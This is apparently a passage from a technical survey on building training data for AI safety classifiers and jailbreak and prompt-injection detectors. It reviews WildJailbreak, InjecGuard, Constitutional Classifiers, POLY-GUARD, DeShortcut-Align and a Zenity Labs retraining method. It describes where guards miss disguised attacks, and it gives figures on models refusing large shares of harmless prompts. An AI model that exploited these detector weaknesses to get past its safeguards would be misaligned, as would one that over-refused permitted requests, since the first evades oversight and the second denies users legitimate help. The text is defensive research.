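A hard negative is a harmless training example that looks like a harmful one. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a collection of 262,000 prompts and replies that includes many hard negatives. Its developers used GPT-4 to find about 105,000 uses of jailbreak tactics in real chat logs and grouped them into 5,700 kinds. They then had language models rewrite plain requests using combinations of these tactics.

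WildJailbreak has four types of prompt: plain harmful requests, plain harmless requests that resemble them, harmful requests in jailbreak style, and harmless requests in jailbreak style. Many earlier datasets had almost no examples of the last type, so prompts with a jailbreak template were almost always harmful. In WildJailbreak's experiments, models needed all four types to refuse harmful requests without refusing too many harmless ones. However, these experiments trained chat models rather than separate classifiers.

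Using the same rewriting method for both labels keeps the rewriting model's style from revealing the label. But the developers also discarded harmful rewrites that another model judged low-risk, and such a filter can't apply to harmless requests. The remaining harmful prompts may therefore be unusually explicit, and so easier to recognise than real jailbreaks.

Two years later, Waibl and colleagues found in a comparison that specialised detectors still often flagged harmless requests written in jailbreak style. For an operator who wants to catch every attempted jailbreak, however, WildJailbreak's harmless examples in that style would be mislabelled.

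### Harmless prompts with trigger words

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, applied the same idea to single words. They compared how often words appeared in prompt injections and in ordinary prompts, then chose 113 words typical of attacks. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write NotInject, a test set of 339 harmless sentences that each contain one, two or three of those words.

The 113 prompts with three trigger words that Li, Yu and colleagues used in 2026 match the description of NotInject's hardest third. If they are the same prompts, the results show how detectors have changed:

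| Detector | Flagged in 2024, all 339 prompts | Flagged in 2026, three-word prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (version 2 in 2026) | 99% | 12% |
| deepset | 95% | 88% |
| FMOPS | 94% | 87% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43% | 54% |
| Lakera Guard | 12% | 58% |

Meta's detector improved greatly, although NotInject has been public since 2024 and a later developer could have trained on it. Lakera Guard got worse. In 2024 it flagged 42 of the 339 prompts, so it flagged at most 37 percent of those with three trigger words. The product or its settings must therefore have changed.

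Li and Liu also trained their own detector. They began with 20 public datasets and found that attacks in some formats, such as spreadsheets, were rare. They therefore used GPT-4o-mini to generate more attacks in 17 formats, including e-mail, program code and web pages. The 435 generated examples they added were all attacks.

Next, they looked for words that the detector had wrongly learned as signs of an attack. They gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token that the detector flagged was a misleading cue. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless prompts containing flagged tokens, and the researchers retrained the detector from scratch. The table shows the error rates:

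| Training data | Harmless with trigger words, flagged | Other harmless, flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 24.8% | 21.5% | 29.8% |
| With added attacks | 35.7% | 18.6% | 24.1% |
| With added harmless prompts | 10.6% | 15.3% | 28.4% |
| With both | 12.7% | 14.3% | 22.6% |

The added attacks made up less than 3 percent of all attacks in the data, yet false alarms on prompts with trigger words rose from 84 to 121 out of 339. This is probably because the new attacks contained more trigger words, with no new harmless prompts to balance them. Part of the rise could also be ordinary variation between training runs.

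NotInject tests words, so these results don't show whether the detector also learned to treat the 17 formats as signs of an attack. The researchers added about 26 attacks per format, and their data had about four harmless prompts for every attack. If a format appeared nowhere else in the data, they would have needed about 100 harmless examples of it to keep its likelihood ratio at 1.

Retraining from scratch mattered, because when Li and Liu instead continued training the biased detector on the new harmless prompts, it still flagged 31.9 percent of the prompts with trigger words. They also tried a general method from 2021 for reducing shortcuts, which lowered that rate to 13.3 percent, but the detector then missed 34.5 percent of attacks.

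GPT-4o-mini wrote the harmless training prompts from the same instruction that produced NotInject, so the detector may have learned to treat that model's style as a sign of harmlessness. This would inflate the NotInject result. But style can't explain the whole improvement, because false alarms also became less frequent on harmless prompts from other sources. Testing tokens one at a time also can't reveal cues such as length, layout or combinations of words.

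Li and Liu later renamed the detector PIGuard. PIGuard did best on prompt injections among the systems Waibl and colleagues compared.

### Generating data from written rules

Developers can also generate most of the data themselves, which gives them more control over what the examples under the two labels have in common. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for its first constitutional classifiers. The developers write a "constitution" that lists forbidden and allowed topics. A language model without safety training then writes prompts on these topics and replies to them.

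One of these classifiers was meant to detect only information about chemical weapons. Its allowed topics included household chemistry and everyday requests such as film reviews. They also included harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as planning a fraud, so that the classifier would learn to detect the specific harm rather than wrongdoing in general.

This design avoids two cues described in earlier sections. The same model writes the harmful and the harmless replies, so its style does not reveal the label. The developers also remove refusals from the generated replies. The classifier therefore can't learn from these replies that a refusal means the reply is safe, but it also can't learn to ignore a refusal that comes before harmful text.

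The developers then translate and paraphrase the examples, vary the system prompt, and rewrite texts in the style of known jailbreaks. These changes affect how well language or style predicts the label only if they are more common under one label. If a developer translates 30 percent of the harmful examples into French but only 10 percent of the harmless ones, being in French triples the odds that an example is labeled harmful. The training data for Anthropic's prototype included altered examples of both labels, but Sharma and colleagues do not report how common each change was under each label.

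They also don't break down length or layout by label, and they withhold some details for security. They do report that inputs in a sample of 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges averaged about 19,000 tokens. In the experiments comparing classifiers of different sizes, they left out training examples over 100,000 tokens. Without lengths by label, an outsider can't tell whether the classifiers had a length cue to learn.

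The harmless queries could also introduce cues. Anthropic's summary of the study mentions a fixed set of them from a contractor. If the contractor supplied no harmful queries, the contractor's style predicts the harmless label.

In the experiments, adding examples from the list of allowed topics improved robustness by more than 40 percent, even though the classifiers trained without them still had the general pool of harmless text. Removing any one of three groups of allowed topics made performance worse. Detection generally improved as the developers used more kinds of rewriting, including on 5,681 test jailbreak attempts that used methods absent from the training data.

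The protected model blocked over 95 percent of a broader set of 10,000 generated jailbreaks, while the model alone blocked 14 percent. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The prototype had refused about 44 percent of traffic, and the changes since then included a much longer list of allowed topics.

False alarms remained common on difficult chemistry. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of chemistry questions from MMLU but 26 percent of those from GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' limited ability, because larger ones usually did better. The training topics may also have contributed, since most of the allowed ones cover household or school chemistry, and advanced vocabulary may have appeared mainly in harmful examples.

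The developers also tried adding automatically generated attacks, many of them long conversations. To keep the labels balanced, they added about as many harmless conversations on dangerous topics, such as how civilians can protect themselves. This balanced the topics and the number of examples, but not necessarily their length. They later dropped this material because some of the harmless conversations were so close to forbidden topics that they made the labels unreliable.

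A classifier can also inherit cues from the model it starts from. Anthropic's classifiers worked better when developers started from a model without safety training. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a safety-trained model already applies a broader definition of harm, for example by treating any discussion of explosives as harmful, which conflicts with the narrower definition in the constitution.

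In one case, the developers instructed the classifier to flag every attempt to set up coded communication, whatever the message was about. A cipher is not a spurious cue for this operator, because its definition of harm includes the form of a message.

For comparison, Sharma and colleagues tested a general model with labelled examples in its prompt. They alternated equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, all under 1,000 tokens so that they would fit. This cap limits how much the two groups can differ in length, but they can still differ, and Schoch and Ji found that a difference of a few tokens can be enough to bias a model.

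### Writing a safe version of each unsafe example

Hard negatives can be even closer to harmful examples if a developer derives each one from a particular harmful text. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *POLY-GUARD* for a benchmark of more than 100,000 examples. They extracted over 1,000 rules from the safety policies of companies, regulators and professional bodies. They had language models with little safety training write texts that broke each rule, then used a second instruction to turn these into harmless texts on the same topic. They then presented both kinds as statements, requests and conversations.

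Topic therefore predicts the label poorly, and so does format if both labels appear equally often in each. The pairs proved hard for the 19 guards that Kang and colleagues tested. The table shows the results for five of them, with F1 followed by unsafe recall:

| Guard | Messaging | Finance | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 71.1 / 81.6 | 90.4 / 86.0 | 63.8 / 54.6 | 85.0 / 90.0 |
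| WildGuard | 76.0 / 85.1 | 86.5 / 77.1 | 55.0 / 50.3 | 80.2 / 86.2 |
| MDJudge 2 | 73.7 / 72.4 | 76.9 / 62.8 | 56.5 / 45.0 | 89.1 / 90.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 / 54.8 | 58.5 / 60.6 | 39.0 / 29.0 | 83.5 / 75.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.7 / 29.6 | 1.9 / 1.0 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 51.3 / 51.9 |

If half of the examples are harmful, a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 66.7. On requests to generate code, none of the 19 guards reached that score, and the best had 64.0. Many of the errors were misses, and Kang and colleagues conclude that guards are more prone to miss harm than to raise false alarms. Guards also did better on conversations than on single requests, so format still affected the results, though a conversation may contain more evidence of intent because the user reveals it gradually.

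These results show that such pairs are difficult for existing guards, but not that training on them would help. Training on them could also create a new cue, because every harmless text has been through an extra rewriting step, which may leave behind longer sentences or words such as "awareness" and "compliance". A baseline trained only on length and word counts could reveal such a cue.

### Contrastive words and consistent formats

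Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, combined hard negatives with a direct penalty for relying on format. They use "format" to mean the chat template, the fixed markers and instructions that software puts around a user's message. They trained language models to refuse harmful requests themselves rather than act as external filters. They did not test length or bullet points.

To find words that trigger refusals, they hide one token of a harmful prompt at a time and measure how much the probability of a known refusal changes:

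sensitivity = |average log-probability of the refusal with the token hidden − average with the full prompt|

They take up to 15 of the most sensitive tokens from each prompt, and GPT-4o writes a harmless request that contains them. This puts the same words under both labels. For the format cue, they process each harmful prompt a second time while preventing the model from attending to the template, and train it to give the same safe reply:

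loss = loss with the template + 0.5 × loss without the template

The table shows the effect of each part on a model with 7 billion parameters. "Blocked" is the share of harmful prompts that the model does not comply with, averaged over three tests. "Drop" is how many points that share falls without the template.

| Training | Blocked | Drop without template | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
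| Fine-tuning, ordinary | 90.2% | 12.8 | 48.7% |
| Fine-tuning, contrastive words only | 85.9% | 14.4 | 28.0% |
| Fine-tuning, consistency only | 91.1% | 4.8 | 48.0% |
| Fine-tuning, both | 86.1% | 3.6 | 33.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, ordinary | 99.9% | 6.5 | 74.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, contrastive words only | 98.4% | 12.9 | 28.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, consistency only | 99.3% | 2.6 | 70.0% |
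| Reinforcement learning, both | 97.1% | 3.6 | 31.0% |

Contrastive examples greatly reduced refusals of harmless prompts but did not reduce the model's reliance on the format cue. When combined with reinforcement learning, they doubled the drop caused by removing the template. The model may have relied more on the template because words had become less useful for predicting the right response. Consistency training reduced reliance on the format cue but did less to reduce refusals of harmless prompts, so Liu and colleagues needed both methods.

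Much of the benefit came from adding harmless examples, even ones built around random words. Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 48.7 to 28.0 percent when the researchers built the examples around the sensitive words, and to 35.3 percent when they used randomly chosen words. But the model trained with random words blocked only 80.2 percent of harmful prompts.

A paired test directly shows the effect of sensitive words. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked 98.7 percent of 150 harmful prompts, but it also refused 94.7 percent of 150 harmless prompts containing the same words. With the full method, the model blocked 98.0 percent of the harmful prompts and refused 32.7 percent of the harmless ones. The harmless prompts came from the same procedure as the training examples, which could have made the test too easy, but the average refusal rate on three outside tests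 was about the same.

The consistency step may create a new cue. During fine-tuning, the researchers applied it only to harmful prompts, so whenever the template was hidden, the correct response was a refusal. A model could learn that a missing template means the prompt is harmful, and it would still score well on harmful prompts. The researchers report results without the template only for harmful prompts, so the published figures cannot rule this out. Adding the consistency step to the contrastive examples did raise refusals of harmless prompts by 5.7 points in fine-tuning, but that is only 17 of 300 prompts. Hiding the template for harmless prompts too would remove the cue.

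The size of the improvement also depends on the model. On Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning with both parts reduced the drop without a template only from 15.8 to 12.9 points. On a smaller Qwen model, it reduced the average drop over three training runs per method from 23.8 to 11.9 points.

### Training on attacks alone

*Moving The Decision Boundary of LLM Safety Classifiers*, from the security company Zenity Labs, describes a method that starts from a dataset with no harmless examples. The researchers ran Prompt Guard 2 on attacks from LLMail-Inject, a collection of 208,095 prompt injections, and the classifier caught about 30 percent. They then trained it to make its activations for the missed attacks more like those for the attacks it had caught.

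Detection of attacks from the same collection rose to 99.2 percent. The post also reports that the new version caught 1,826 of the 1,841 attacks that the original had missed. That is also 99.2 percent, so the first figure may refer only to those attacks. Either way, detection of familiar attacks improved greatly.

On other datasets, the new version had the highest AUC of the detectors compared, but it gave some harmless inputs extremely high scores. ProtectAI's detector did better when thresholds allowed only 0.1 percent false positives. Rescaling the scores would not fix this, although Zenity Labs calls it a calibration problem, meaning that the scores no longer match the true probability of harm. A threshold set for a fixed false positive rate depends only on how inputs rank, so the new version must rank some harmless inputs above many attacks. AUC can hide this because it averages over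 all pairs of attacks and harmless inputs, while a strict threshold depends on the few harmless inputs with the highest scores.

The choice of data is a likely explanation. Missed and detected attacks in one collection share features besides their harmful purpose, such as the layout of an e-mail. Making their activations more alike can lead the classifier to rely more on those features as signs of an attack, and a dataset without harmless e-mails does nothing to counter this. Zenity Labs did not test this explanation. It recommends the method when people review the flags, and warns against using it to block inputs automatically.

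### Adding filler to both labels

Developers can easily make the same mistake when training on long inputs. Suppose a developer has 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts and wants a guard to find harm in long documents. The developer puts 250 of the harmful prompts inside encyclopedia articles and leaves the harmless ones unchanged, though 5 of them already contain encyclopedia text.

| Examples that receive filler | Harmful with filler | Harmless with filler | Likelihood ratio of filler |
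|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful only | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| Harmless only | 1% | 50% | 0.02 |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 1 |

If only the harmful training examples contain filler, a guard that has fully learned the cue multiplies the odds of harm by 50 whenever an input contains an encyclopedia article. An input with a 5 percent chance of being harmful would then score 72 percent. The guard would catch nearly every padded attack in a test, and the developer would notice the fault only by testing it on long harmless documents. If only the harmless examples contain filler, the guard would learn to let padded attacks through.

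Harmful and harmless examples therefore need the same filler, at the same lengths and from the same sources, with passages inserted in the same way. If harmful passages are pasted into articles while the harmless examples are ordinary articles, the sudden change of topic becomes a sign of harm. Chen and colleagues avoid this in their test set by inserting both harmful and harmless passages at the same five positions, from start to end. A developer could build training data in the same way, using contracts, code and chats as well as encyclopedia text so that the guard doesn't learn to handle only one kind of filler.

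Developers should also screen filler the same way for both labels. If a developer removes sensitive vocabulary from the text around harmful passages but not from harmless documents, a guard can learn to treat sensitive vocabulary in a long document as a sign of safety.

Padding harmful and harmless examples equally removes the learned cue, but the guard still has to detect a short harmful passage among thousands of harmless tokens. It can learn to do this from long training examples, as the attention probe on Gemini did, though that training took 22 times the resources.
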